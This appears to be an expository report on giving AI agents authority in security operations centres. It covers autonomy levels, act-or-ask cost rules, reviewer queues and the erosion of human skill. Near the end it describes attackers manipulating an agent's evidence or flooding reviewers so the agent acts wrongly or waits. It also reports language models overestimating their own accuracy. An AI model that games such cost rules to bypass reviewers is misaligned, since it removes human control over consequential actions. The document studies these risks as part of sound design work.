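The assistants in those two field studies looked things up and drafted text. A SOC that wants agents to do more has to decide which other tasks to hand over and how much authority agents should have for each. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* (Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, 2025), published at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), proposes a systematic way to decide. The researchers work at a French research institute, the security firm Airbus Protect and RTE, France's electricity transmission operator.

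### Twenty-nine functions

The scheme breaks a SOC's work into 29 functions. Thirteen establish what is happening on the network, for example by collecting logs, running detection rules and ranking alerts. Eleven cover the response, from planning it to executing each command. The remaining five help the SOC learn, and include investigating past attacks, writing reports and sharing intelligence.

Yaich and colleagues then classify each function in three ways. The type of thinking can be fast (recognising a familiar pattern), slow (deliberate reasoning) or none (software does the job). The attention needed can be high, low (an analyst can fit the task in between others) or none. An analyst may do the work alone ("individual"), with other SOC staff ("collective") or with people outside security, such as a payroll manager ("collaborative").

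The best candidates for automation are tasks that one person can do with fast thinking and little attention. Very few functions qualify, among them extracting data, triggering a detection rule and executing a containment command. Most of the important work, such as planning a response, requires slow thinking and close attention from several people.

These labels measure the burden on people but not the damage a mistake can do. Sending the command that isolates a server takes little thought, so it counts as well suited to automation under this scheme, but it may stop the pay run. A SOC would need to check each action separately, for instance by comparing the downsides of acting with those of asking a person first, or by starting from the action's risk, as the NCSC's framework does.

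### Four kinds of agent and five levels

Yaich and colleagues match the functions to four kinds of agent:

| Agent | What it does | Autonomy level | Possible job in the clerk's incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Informs and recommends, but never acts by itself | 1–2 | Lists the clerk's recent sign-ins |
| Auto-Pilot | Carries out fixed actions in stable conditions | 2–3 | Closes routine alerts that match a known harmless pattern |
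| Companion | Reasons with the analyst about problems that need interpretation | 3–4 | Helps work out whether the intruder had another way in |
| Operator | Decides and acts within agreed limits | 4 and above | Isolates the clerk's laptop |

The names are confusing for readers of the other research. An "Operator" here is software, and the university's Companion would count as an "Assistant" because it cannot act.

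The levels come from aviation and self-driving cars, where they usually run from 0 to 5. At Level 0 a person does everything. The system makes suggestions at Level 1 and carries out set tasks under supervision at Level 2. At Level 3 it works alone in known conditions but requests help when its confidence is low, at Level 4 it needs little oversight, and at Level 5 it needs none. Yaich and colleagues consider six levels too fine-grained for a SOC, where data is incomplete and threats keep changing, so they keep Level 0 and merge the other five into four.

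This leaves five levels, but the agents' ranges overlap, and "4 and above" makes sense only on the longer scale. An agent at Level 2 could be an Assistant, which never acts by itself, or an Auto-Pilot, which does. An analyst who saw "Level 2" on a screen would not know whether the agent could change anything on the network.

*Augmented Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (Roch, 2024), a study of security experts' views, uses five levels: decision support, human approval, human veto, automated with information provision, and fully automated. These would work better as labels because the analyst can tell from most of them what to do. For example, "human veto" means that the agent will act unless somebody stops it, so the screen needs a countdown and a stop button.

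### Three functions on the screen

Triage is close to the scheme's ideal case for automation. Yaich and colleagues give rapid triage as an example of fast thinking, triage dashboards as an example of low attention, and dismissing a simple alert as an example of individual work. An Auto-Pilot could therefore close the routine alerts and report them in one line, such as "Closed 212 backup alerts; 3 others did not fit the pattern". Since the analyst will only glance at this summary between other jobs, the three exceptions should appear separately and stay visible until someone opens them.

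Each function has one label, but some cases within it are more dangerous than others. The payroll computer's tunnel alert looked like ten harmless ones from students' computers. Yaich and colleagues recognise that routine work often turns into careful reasoning when a signal is ambiguous or the stakes are high. The interface therefore needs a rule for when to switch displays. For example, it could always show the full table of evidence for an unknown program on a finance computer, however familiar the alert looks.

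Choosing a remedy needs slow thinking and high attention from several SOC staff, so it suits a Companion. The screen should show the options side by side (isolate the payroll server, block only its outside connections, or keep watching), with the likely effect of each on the intruder and on the pay run. Everyone involved should see the same version, because two analysts can interpret the same data differently, and payroll staff may interpret it differently again. Showing who has agreed to what would also help.

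The scheme splits the question on the live screen about the payroll server into several functions: identifying possible remedies, estimating their impact, choosing one and executing it. Estimating the impact is collaborative work, since the payroll manager knows best how an hour's outage would affect the organisation. But the analyst had only until 14:03 to answer, and a group cannot deliberate properly in two minutes, however good the screen is. The scheme does not account for deadlines, but it can help a SOC identify the slow, shared decisions it should make before an attack, so that only the execution remains when the alert fires.

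By the same criteria, the closing report on an ordinary ticket needs slow thinking but little attention, because one analyst can write it between other tasks. An Assistant can draft it, but the analyst will probably be interrupted while checking the draft, so the screen should mark which statements they have already checked and highlight any evidence that has arrived since. The report on a serious incident is collaborative, because managers and lawyers will read it and perhaps contribute. They need a plain-language version generated from the same records as the technical one.

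### Collaboration is mostly an aspiration

The May 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* uses a simpler division. In automation, the AI runs by itself. In augmentation, it gives the analyst information but leaves the decision to them. In collaboration, the analyst and the AI adapt to each other, for example when the AI learns from the analyst's corrections. Auto-Pilots and Operators belong under automation, Assistants under augmentation, and Companions roughly under collaboration.

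Of the survey's 87 core studies, 55 concern automation, 25 augmentation and only 7 collaboration. No second coder labelled the studies independently, and the count of seven may be too high. One of the seven is the study of 45 analysts using GPT-4, in which 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations, and a single question and answer leaves little room for either side to adapt.

DeepCASE, a 2022 system, is a better example. It groups similar sequences of events, and the analyst labels a whole group instead of each event. In its evaluation, this cut analysts' workload by about 90%. Labelling by group also means that one click can decide hundreds of alerts, so the screen should show a group's least typical members before the analyst labels the group. If the payroll computer's tunnel were grouped with the students', it should be among the members shown.

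The AAAI scheme gives much of a SOC's hardest work to the "Companion", the kind of agent with the least research behind it. The choice may still be right, but a SOC that buys a Companion cannot yet be sure how well it will work.

The survey also concludes that the evidence does not yet support full autonomy for security-critical decisions. This conclusion reflects the limits of the evidence more than those of the agents. Only 9 of the 87 studies used real SOC data or a working deployment, while 65 relied on public benchmarks and 13 on simulations or other limited evidence. The studies date back to 2015, so many of them tested systems far weaker than current agents.

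A SOC would struggle to fill this gap from its own records. The survey cites a measurement at one large SOC, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a SOC with 500 alerts a day would see a real attack about once every 20 days. The survey gives a 2% miss rate as a typical limit for alert filters. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misses fewer attacks than that, the SOC would need about 150 attacks in a row without a miss, which would take about eight years. Simulated attacks would provide this evidence much sooner, provided they resembled real ones.

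### The Army Cyber Institute's three questions

In *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure*, Hauptman (2025) starts with the team's shortages instead of its tasks. Hauptman, a US Army cyber officer who also led the survey on setting autonomy by phase of work, suggests that an organisation ask three questions before adding an AI teammate.

The organisation first asks whether it lacks capacity or capability. A capacity gap is a shortage of skills that the team used to have, perhaps because people have retired or left. If the cause is poor pay or conditions, the organisation should improve those, because using AI to replace people in work that suits them may drive others away. AI makes more sense where few people want to train for the work. A capability gap is a new need that the existing staff cannot meet, and Hauptman thinks an AI teammate is almost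 always worth having in that case.

Next, the organisation defines the AI's tasks and autonomy, much as it would write a job description. AI suits work that involves large amounts of data or strictly applying predefined actions, while people are better at nuanced judgement and unfamiliar situations. To count as a teammate, the AI must at least be able to carry out a whole task once a person approves it, so an Assistant would not qualify.

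The final question is how the AI will fit into the team, including how it communicates and whether it follows the team's ethical code. Hauptman suggests that a team sharing a workplace may trust an AI more readily if it has a physical form. A SOC should be cautious about this, because Yaich and colleagues cite an experiment in which a human-like AI teammate reduced communication between the people on the team. If two analysts need to talk through a remedy, a panel in the ticket is probably safer than an avatar.

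In a SOC, the question about gaps separates two problems that sales material tends to merge. An organisation that cannot fill its night shift has a capacity gap, which better pay might solve. Failing to contain an intruder who reaches a second computer in 27 seconds is a capability gap, because people could not respond that quickly however many were hired.

But a capability gap is also where the team is least able to check the agent's work. If nobody on the staff understands a power station's control network, an agent that does will be valuable, but nobody will notice when it is wrong. Hauptman warns that people become worse at detecting an AI's failures as its autonomy rises, which is hard to reconcile with "almost always". A safer version would require the organisation, before the agent starts work, to name somebody inside or outside the organisation who can judge that work.

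### Description or prediction?

Yaich and colleagues leave testing in working SOCs to future work, and Hauptman calls the three questions a conversation starter and offers no case studies. For now, both schemes describe work but do not predict performance. To do so, the AAAI scheme would need to include a claim such as "handing triage to an agent saves more time and causes fewer errors than handing over the choice of remedy", and someone would have to test it.

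The survey proposes measuring the speedup from AI as the time a task takes by hand divided by the time it takes with AI, including waiting, checking, switching between tools and finishing whatever the AI left undone. A SOC could calculate this for each function and see whether the functions that the scheme recommends automating score highest. The SOC would also have to count missed attacks, because analysts can raise the score by skipping the checking.

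Yaich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and there were modest gains in creative tasks. This suggests that agents will help more with drafting reports than with choosing remedies, which agrees with what practitioners told Thurner's team. However, a pair that does worse than the AI alone may still do better than the person alone, which is the relevant comparison where the SOC would not let the agent decide by itself.

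The paper also classifies maintaining detection rules inconsistently, as a low-attention task in one passage and a high-attention task in another. Perhaps one passage refers to tidying up an old rule and the other to designing a new one. If so, the function is too broad for a single label, and two SOCs using the scheme could reach opposite conclusions about the same work.

### Tasks that depend on one another

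Both schemes assign tasks or roles one at a time, but each task in a SOC depends on the output of an earlier one. Suppose a filter passes on 98% of real attacks, triage ranks 95% of those high enough for someone to open, and a third program links 95% of those to the right incident. If the errors are independent, only about 88% of attacks get through all three steps correctly and reach the person who chooses a remedy. That person cannot make up for the earlier errors by being careful.

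Early mistakes also affect later choices. In the clerk's case, a triage agent might decide that the unfamiliar device is the clerk's new phone. An Assistant would then summarise the sign-in as harmless, and a Companion would offer a choice between closing the ticket and reminding the clerk to register new devices. Even if the analysts deliberated slowly, attentively and together, as the scheme requires, either option would leave the intruder in the network.

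*The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025) describes the same danger in chains of agents. A wrong early hypothesis leads to a poor query, whose results seem to support the hypothesis. A second agent can check the first one's work, but if it approves a mistake, the mistake spreads quickly. Vinay found no benchmark that measures a SOC's whole workflow from alert to report, so we can infer little from good scores on separate tasks about how well agents perform those tasks in a chain.

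One partial solution is to show earlier assumptions on later screens. The remedy screen could begin with "This assumes that the new device belongs to the clerk. Nobody has confirmed it." The analyst could then ring the clerk before considering the options. Somebody should also inspect a random sample of the alerts that the filter removed, since no later screen will show them.

### What happens to human skill

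Handing routine cases to agents also affects the skills of the people who remain. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less prepared when it fails. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had gained from manual work, which later generations would not have. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) extends this worry to security staff who leave log analysis to agents.

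Today's analysts learned what ordinary traffic looks like by sorting thousands of dull alerts. ISC2 (2026), a professional body for security staff, published a prediction that new recruits will instead supervise models and validate their output, with formal training and senior mentors. The AAAI scheme similarly adds a thirtieth function, overseeing the agents, which at the most junior level may mean approving an agent's proposals for triage and containment. Someone who has never done triage would probably struggle to judge it well. Overseeing agents presumably also needs slow thinking and high attention, so some of the burden that the scheme removes will come back.

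Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight needs. This is a position paper, and direct measurements of lost skill are rare. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, found only one such measurement, from a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who used a camera to look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months after.

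The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI prompting them where to look, which would be easier to reverse. Triage resembles this work because both involve looking for rare signs of trouble. But the doctors still found a growth in more than a fifth of examinations, whereas an analyst may wait weeks for a real attack and so gets far less practice.

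Tariq and colleagues report the opposite effect. People who had worked with the language model showed signs of learning when they later worked alone. The evidence is weak because each participant judged only three emails in each phase of the phishing task, but an assistant that explains itself could plausibly teach a beginner. Even if it does, it may not maintain an expert's skills.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and planted errors that test whether the overseer is paying attention. If a SOC with 500 alerts a day gave analysts 25 of them (5%) to handle without AI, at 15 minutes each, the work would take a little over six hours, or most of one person's shift. That is a noticeable share of a ten-person team's time, but a small one if the agent handles most of the other 475 alerts.

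Planted errors take fewer resources and would show a SOC which analysts had stopped checking. They are also a form of surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. If managers used the results in appraisals, analysts would have good reason to query everything the agent did, and the alert queue would soon be as long as before. It would be better to respond to a missed error by giving the analyst a break or a week of unaided work.

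## Calculating when an agent should act and when it should ask

When a SOC gives an agent the job of containing intruders, someone must still decide whether it should isolate the payroll server at once or ask an analyst first. The answer depends on how likely the attack is to be real and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response* (2020), by Booker and Musman of MITRE, which also produced the teaming guide, proposed a way to calculate such choices. It argued that people could depend on an agent acting at machine speed if its choices followed from costs and preferences they had supplied beforehand.

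### Defending a network of four computers

Booker and Musman treat cyber defence as a partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP), in which the defender acts repeatedly without being sure which computers the attacker controls. A POMDP includes the possible states of the network, the defender's possible actions and the observations its sensors can produce. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the network moves from state s to state s′ when the defender takes action a. O(s, a, z) is the probability of observing z if action a leads to state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The defender holds a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each belief, and solving the problem means finding the policy that earns the most reward on average.

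In their worked example, two of the four computers are targets, and each sits behind an intermediate computer that the attacker must take first. On each turn, the defender can reset either intermediate computer, reset everything or do nothing. Points represent the preferences. The defender gains 10 points for each turn that both targets are safe. If the attacker takes a target, the defender loses 800 points and the game ends. The defender also loses 30 points for resetting one computer and 50 for resetting everything.

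A simplified calculation shows how the points determine the action. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 5% chance that the attacker controls an intermediate computer, and the sensor on that computer is wrong 10% of the time. One warning raises the belief to 32% and a second raises it to 81%. In one of Booker and Musman's scenarios, the attacker does nothing on 90% of turns. If the loss of a target is set at 800 points, waiting another turn risks about 0.32 × 0.1 × 800 = 26 points after the first warning and 65 after the second. A reset loses 30 points, so a defender looking one turn ahead would wait after the first warning and reset after the second. If the operator had set the loss of a target at 300 points instead, the defender would keep waiting even at 81%, because the risk would be 24 points.

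The full solutions look many turns ahead and are far harder to follow. For some versions of this tiny network, a diagram of the best policy has more than 100,000 nodes. No operator could check that by reading it, so operators influence the policy mostly through the points. Booker and Musman say they chose their points "somewhat arbitrarily".

For larger networks, the planner samples possible futures in a simulator, picks the most promising next action, then plans again. The simulator sorts attacks into six groups by their effect, such as interrupting a service or modifying data, and connects each effect to the organisation's work, so an operator can state how much harm a falsified sales file would do without knowing how an attacker might falsify it. Operators can also supply their initial beliefs about the network and the standard procedures they want the planner to follow.

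Booker and Musman tried this on a simulated business that combines sales and inventory files. The attacker stole a user's credentials, moved to the file server and prepared to alter the files. The sensors missed the theft but detected the move, and the planner restored the server. This removed the attacker, but the attacker still had the credentials and could come straight back. When the planner could also disable the account, it did that instead, as long as disabling accounts was not too costly.

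This response is sensible and would also suit the finance clerk's case. But it came from a simulation with a known type of attacker, and Booker and Musman did not compare the planner with human analysts. They describe the agent's reliability as well characterised because its decisions follow rational principles. That description holds only if the probabilities and costs in the model are about right.

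Later researchers have improved the methods more than the evidence that they work. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) reduces the problem to choosing when to intervene. Its learned policies performed almost as well as a defender who knew exactly when the intrusion began, though they did worse against a stealthy attacker than a noisy one. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) could not compare its strategies directly with earlier ones, because nearly all of those were built for their own simulations.

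### Adding the choice to ask

The four-computer example doesn't include asking the analyst as an action. Booker and Musman suggest that people could delegate some responses completely, or use automated responses to buy time while analysts assess the situation, but they don't calculate when to do each.

An older line of research calculates when an agent should act and when it should ask. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described a Microsoft assistant that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The assistant did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was middling, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment if it was high. The thresholds depended on the expected benefits and harms of each option.

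DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, give the simplest modern rule. If asking costs c and an uncorrected mistake costs L, an agent should ask whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − c/L. With a £20 review and a £20,000 mistake, it should ask unless it is at least 99.9% sure. This rule assumes that the reviewer is always right, an assumption that *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops. When the agent has no further work to do, the threshold becomes q − c/L, where q is the probability that the reviewer is right. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time lowers the threshold to 94.9%, since there is little point in the agent consulting someone less reliable than itself. Neither threshold includes the damage an intruder does while the agent waits.

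Software can also learn from examples when to ask, which researchers call learning to defer. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) defines the aim as minimising the sum of the machine's losses on the cases it keeps and the person's losses on the cases it passes on. The machine should therefore pass on the cases where the person would do better, which are not always the ones that are hardest for the machine.

Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, applied this to SOC alerts. One model ranked each alert by severity, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning decided which rankings an analyst should check. The agent earned 9 points for sending the analyst a critical alert that the first model had misranked, and lost 5 for sending one it had ranked correctly. Considering each alert separately, the agent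 would gain on average by asking when the chance of such an error was above 5/14, or about 36%. These rewards also reflect somebody's preferences, although less visibly than a list of costs does.

The simulation ran for 12 weeks with 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, who had 48 minutes an hour for reviews that took 1 to 4.5 minutes each. On one dataset, ranking accuracy for critical alerts rose from 84% to 98%. On the other, it rose from 62% to 100%, but only for the alerts the system had time to process, which were 10% of all alerts and 63% of the critical ones. Including the critical alerts the system never reached, accuracy was roughly 86%. The simulated analyst was never wrong, because Jalalvand and colleagues used the datasets' correct answers in place of a person.

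### A rule for one decision

The following rule brings in the reviewer's mistakes and the cost of delay. It is an illustration, and the figures are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the attack is real | 0.9 |
| C | Cost of a wrong containment | £20,000 |
| r | Damage per minute while a real attack continues | £500 |
| d | Delay before the reviewer decides, in minutes | 15 |
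| a | Chance that the reviewer wrongly approves containment | 0.1 |
| b | Chance that the reviewer wrongly rejects it | 0.05 |
| M | Extra loss if the reviewer wrongly rejects it | £100,000 |
| h | Cost of the review | £20 |

If the agent acts at once, the only loss comes from false alarms, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it asks, the organisation pays h for the review. When the attack is real, it also loses rd during the delay and, with probability b, a further M. When the alarm is false, the reviewer still approves the containment with probability a, at a cost of C. The expected cost of asking is therefore h + p(rd + bM) + (1 − p)aC. Acting is cheaper when

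(1 − p)(1 − a)C < p(rd + bM) + h.

The left side is the expected saving from having a reviewer stop a wrong containment. The right side is the expected cost of waiting for the reviewer and of the reviewer stopping a correct containment. With the figures in the table, the left side is £1,800 and the right side is £11,270, so the agent acts without asking. If a wrong containment would cost £2 million, the left side rises to £180,000 and the agent asks.

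Rearranging the rule gives the probability above which the agent should act. For the £20,000 containment it is 59%, far below the 94.9% and 99.9% given by the simpler rules, mainly because waiting is expensive. For the £2 million containment it is 99.3%. A screen that shows only "90% likely to be an attack" omits the threshold for acting. "90% likely; isolating this server needs 99%" would explain why the agent isolated a laptop on the same evidence but is asking about the server. It is uncertain whether such a display would improve analysts' decisions. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) found few experiments on how these signals affect decisions to escalate, particularly where one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

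The rule also omits Horvitz's third option, doing nothing. Ignoring a real attack costs rd + M, the same as a wrong rejection. For the £20,000 containment, asking becomes worthwhile when the probability of an attack reaches about 2%. Below that, the reviewer's occasional wrong approvals would cost more than catching the rare real attacks would save. The agent should leave the computer alone below 2%, ask between 2% and 59%, and act above 59%.

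The decision to act or ask depends heavily on the reviewer's error rates. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulated a SOC whose reviewers recognised 90% of real attacks. When people reviewed 12% of alerts and the system acted on the rest automatically, the SOC stopped 97.1% of attacks and acted on 12.6% of harmless events. When people reviewed everything, it acted on only 0.7% of harmless events but stopped fewer attacks (88.5%).

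Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing some alerts is better than reviewing all or none. Their equations don't quite support this, because they assume that the reviewed alerts are chosen at random. Each additional review then brings the same average gain and the same average loss, so with fixed costs the cheapest policy is to review either everything or nothing. Partial review makes sense when the SOC can identify the alerts where review helps most, which is the aim of the act-or-ask rule.

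Error rates also differ between reviewers. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), three analysts at one organisation worked through the same queue and escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of the alerts, so they can't all have been right. Suppose a wrong containment costs £200,000, which makes the left side of the rule £18,000. The agent should ask if the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of real attacks, but act if the reviewer wrongly rejects 20%, because the right side is then £24,770. A SOC probably wouldn't want its agent to bypass particular analysts, but it could use the same calculation to decide who needs training or a second opinion.

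### Containing first and reviewing afterwards

If an action is reversible, the agent can take it immediately and ask a person whether to keep it. Let k be the cost of a wrong containment that the reviewer reverses after d minutes. The expected cost of containing first is h + pbM + (1 − p)[(1 − a)k + aC]. The damage during the delay, rd, has disappeared because the intruder is already cut off. In its place is the much smaller cost of wrongly isolating a computer for a quarter of an hour. If k is £1,000 and the other figures stay the same, the expected costs are:

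| Cost of a wrong containment that nobody reverses | Act without review | Ask first | Contain, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £2,000 | £11,470 | £4,810 |
| £200,000 | £20,000 | £13,270 | £6,610 |
| £2,000,000 | £200,000 | £31,270 | £24,610 |

In the second and third rows, containing first is better than both alternatives. In the first row, review does more harm than good, because the reviewer has a 5% chance of reconnecting a real intruder and correcting a wrong containment saves little. Review would be worthwhile in that row if a wrong containment cost more than about £51,000. Containing first is better than asking as long as fifteen minutes of wrongful isolation costs less than £75,000.

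This idea has a precedent in office software. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group for more than six months. An early version had to choose once whether to decide by itself or wait for its user, and it failed badly. If the user never replied, for instance, the other people at the meeting were left waiting. The researchers added a third type of action that delayed the decision with little disruption, such as telling everyone that the meeting would start late, and let the assistant pass a decision back and forth with its user. Temporary isolation similarly gives the analyst time to think.

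The calculation also gives a reason to change the live screen for the clerk's incident, which left the payroll server connected unless the analyst answered by 14:03. If the pay run starts in the evening, isolating the server for fifteen minutes in the afternoon might disrupt very little. The agent could isolate it at 14:01 and display "Payroll server isolated. Reconnect by 17:00 or tonight's pay run will fail." The analyst would then have about three hours to decide instead of two minutes. Isolating the server at 16:55 would be much riskier, so k should depend on the time of day as well as the machine.

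Somebody still has to do the review. If nobody does, a wrong isolation eventually incurs the full C, while a timer that reconnects the server automatically may let the intruder back in. Alerting a second person well before the deadline would be safer. The SOC also needs to test that the action is reversible. Reconnecting a laptop is easy, but a database cut off in the middle of a transaction may need repair.

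*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simpler rule for agents in general, which is to ask when confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a budget. The rule works well for purchases and emails, where a delay usually does little harm. During an attack, it would make the agent wait for permission to take an irreversible action even if the intruder was about to destroy something more valuable.

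### How questions delay one another

So far d has been a fixed fifteen minutes, but it depends on how many requests the reviewer already has. Suppose one reviewer takes four minutes per request on average and so can handle 15 an hour. If requests arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, as the simplest queueing model assumes, the mean time from request to decision is 1/(15 − λ) hours, where λ is the number of requests per hour.

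| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean wait plus review |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 12 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes |

At 15 requests an hour, the queue grows without limit. Delays occur because requests arrive in bunches, and a reviewer who is idle at 14:00 cannot use that time on six requests that arrive at 14:10. If every review took exactly four minutes, the mean delay would be shorter but would still rise steeply, from 12 minutes at 12 requests an hour to 32 minutes at 14. In the original model, a second reviewer would cut the 60-minute mean to about five minutes.

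With a £200,000 containment and the table's other figures, the agent should ask if the reviewer will decide within about 30 minutes and act if the wait will be longer. So it should ask when the reviewer is getting 12 requests an hour and act when the reviewer is getting 14, even if the evidence about the attack is identical. An analyst who saw only the actions might think the agent was behaving erratically, so the screen should give the reason, such as "Acted without asking: expected wait 60 minutes."

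Even this version underestimates the harm of asking, because it counts only the delay to the agent's own question. At 12 requests an hour, one more request adds about 100 minutes of waiting and reviewing, 20 for the new request and 80 for the others. If some of the others concern real attacks, delaying them could easily be the largest harm in the calculation.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the delay that deferring one question adds to later ones. It describes a system in which a language model answers some questions and passes others to experts. The system defers a question when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the total loss from deferring, including this delay. The accuracy the model needs to answer alone therefore changes with the backlog. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, ignoring the queue led to greater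 losses when the experts were busy. The experts in this system are always right, so a SOC would need to add its reviewers' mistakes to the calculation.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, reached a similar conclusion about social media posts. Their system makes a provisional decision to keep or remove each post, then sends it for review only if the likely loss from relying on the machine outweighs the congestion in the review queue. Because the flow of posts and the number of reviewers vary, a fixed threshold sends too many posts for review at busy times and too few at quiet ones. The same would apply to a SOC with one analyst on the night shift and four on the day shift.

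Several agents may also need the same analyst at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that an agent cannot decide well whether to ask from its own uncertainty alone, and that scoring each question separately doesn't always put the questions in the best order. Its method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 synthetic cases, it cut costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

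In their model, agents keep working after asking and withdraw a question if they find the answer themselves. In a SOC, an agent that has asked about the payroll server could go on checking the connection logs, and withdraw the question if it found that the "unknown device" was a replacement laptop issued that morning. At 14 requests an hour, withdrawing one in seven before the analyst reached it would cut the load to 12 and the mean wait from 60 minutes to 20.

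### When the figures are wrong

The agent has to estimate p from indirect evidence. In the example that opens *FOE-Dreamer* (2026), an attacker takes control of a web server and triggers a single alert that looks like the alerts for every other malformed request that morning. The defender's data never directly shows that the attacker has control.

A common and serious mistake is to use the detector's accuracy as p. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events, and one event in 10,000 is an attack. In a million events, it will catch 99 of the 100 attacks and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events, so an alert has only about a 1% chance of being real. An agent that used 0.99 for p would isolate about a hundred harmless computers for every infected one.

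Smaller errors can also be costly. If the agent estimates 0.9 but the true figure is 0.5, it will carry out the £20,000 containment when it should have asked, raising the expected cost from £7,270 to £10,000.

Language models make such errors often, and their willingness to ask varies widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of model-condition combinations. When the models were told how accurate their information was, GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to ask at about 53% accuracy, while GPT-5-nano did so only at about 91%. A SOC that replaced one with the other would therefore change how readily its agent acts without asking, even if it kept the same settings.

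These are older and mostly small models, but the advice to measure the threshold before deployment still applies. Training one model to calculate the expected costs step by step produced the right choice almost every time, but only when the prompt stated the accuracy. Otherwise, the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%.

An agent may also be unable to discover that it is overconfident. Saketos and colleagues point out that their system learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the question. If early luck makes the model look reliable on some type of case, it stops asking about that type and never gets the evidence that would correct it. They therefore start from a pessimistic estimate, so the model asks more often until it has a record. A SOC would have a similar problem with the alerts its agent dismisses, which is another reason to review a random sample of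 them.

The costs are often little more than guesses. The fraud-detection method in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) also needs an explicit cost for each kind of mistake, but a bank can estimate those from past losses. Few organisations have had enough attacks on their payroll server to do the same. However, the rule only requires knowing whether the cost of a wrong containment is above or below a threshold. With the original figures, the agent should act if that cost is less than about £125,000 and ask if it is more. A manager who doesn't know whether stopping the pay run would cost £400,000 or £2 million can still be confident that the agent should ask.

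The damage rate r is harder to estimate, because damage rarely grows steadily. An intruder who takes the average 29 minutes to reach a second computer may do little harm during a fifteen-minute review, while one who takes 27 seconds may do most of the harm before the analyst has read the question. The SOC should run the calculation for both cases and see whether the answer changes. If it does, containing first is usually safer if the action is reversible.

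Some harms, such as switching off equipment that keeps a patient alive, should never be weighed against the burden of a review. Scerri's users wanted to forbid certain actions whatever the result of the calculation, and the researchers added constraints that guaranteed this. The configuration screen could apply the proposed costs and prohibitions to last month's alerts and report, for example, "The agent would have isolated 31 laptops and asked about 4 servers." Most managers would spot a mistake in that summary sooner than in a table of costs.

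An attacker who understands the rule can make an intrusion look routine, which lowers p until the agent asks and gives the attacker time while the request waits in the queue. Sending two convincing false alarms an hour to a reviewer who already has 12 requests triples the mean wait. The attacker can also fake evidence that raises p, so that the agent isolates a healthy server and causes an outage. Containing first makes this easier because the agent acts before anyone can notice that the evidence is fake.

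*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) addresses part of the problem by training a policy to choose which alerts to investigate against an attacker who adapts to it. This should help against the kinds of adaptation included in training. A SOC can also require evidence from two sources that the same intruder is unlikely to control, such as the laptop's records and the network's, before the agent isolates anything important.

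Limiting how many computers the agent may isolate in an hour would reduce the damage from false evidence, but real ransomware can also require the agent to isolate fifty in an hour. A single limit would stop the agent when the SOC needed it most. The SOC would do better to set a generous limit for laptops, which people can reconnect quickly, and a limit of one or two for servers, after which the agent has to ask.

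## The UK's approach to choosing which defensive actions to automate

A limit on server isolations reduces the damage an agent's mistakes can do, but a SOC first has to decide which actions the agent may take. In September 2026, the NCSC published a framework for estimating the risk of a defensive action and finding the lowest-risk ones to automate. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, presented it in a blog post, *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026).

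### Why defenders cannot simply copy attackers

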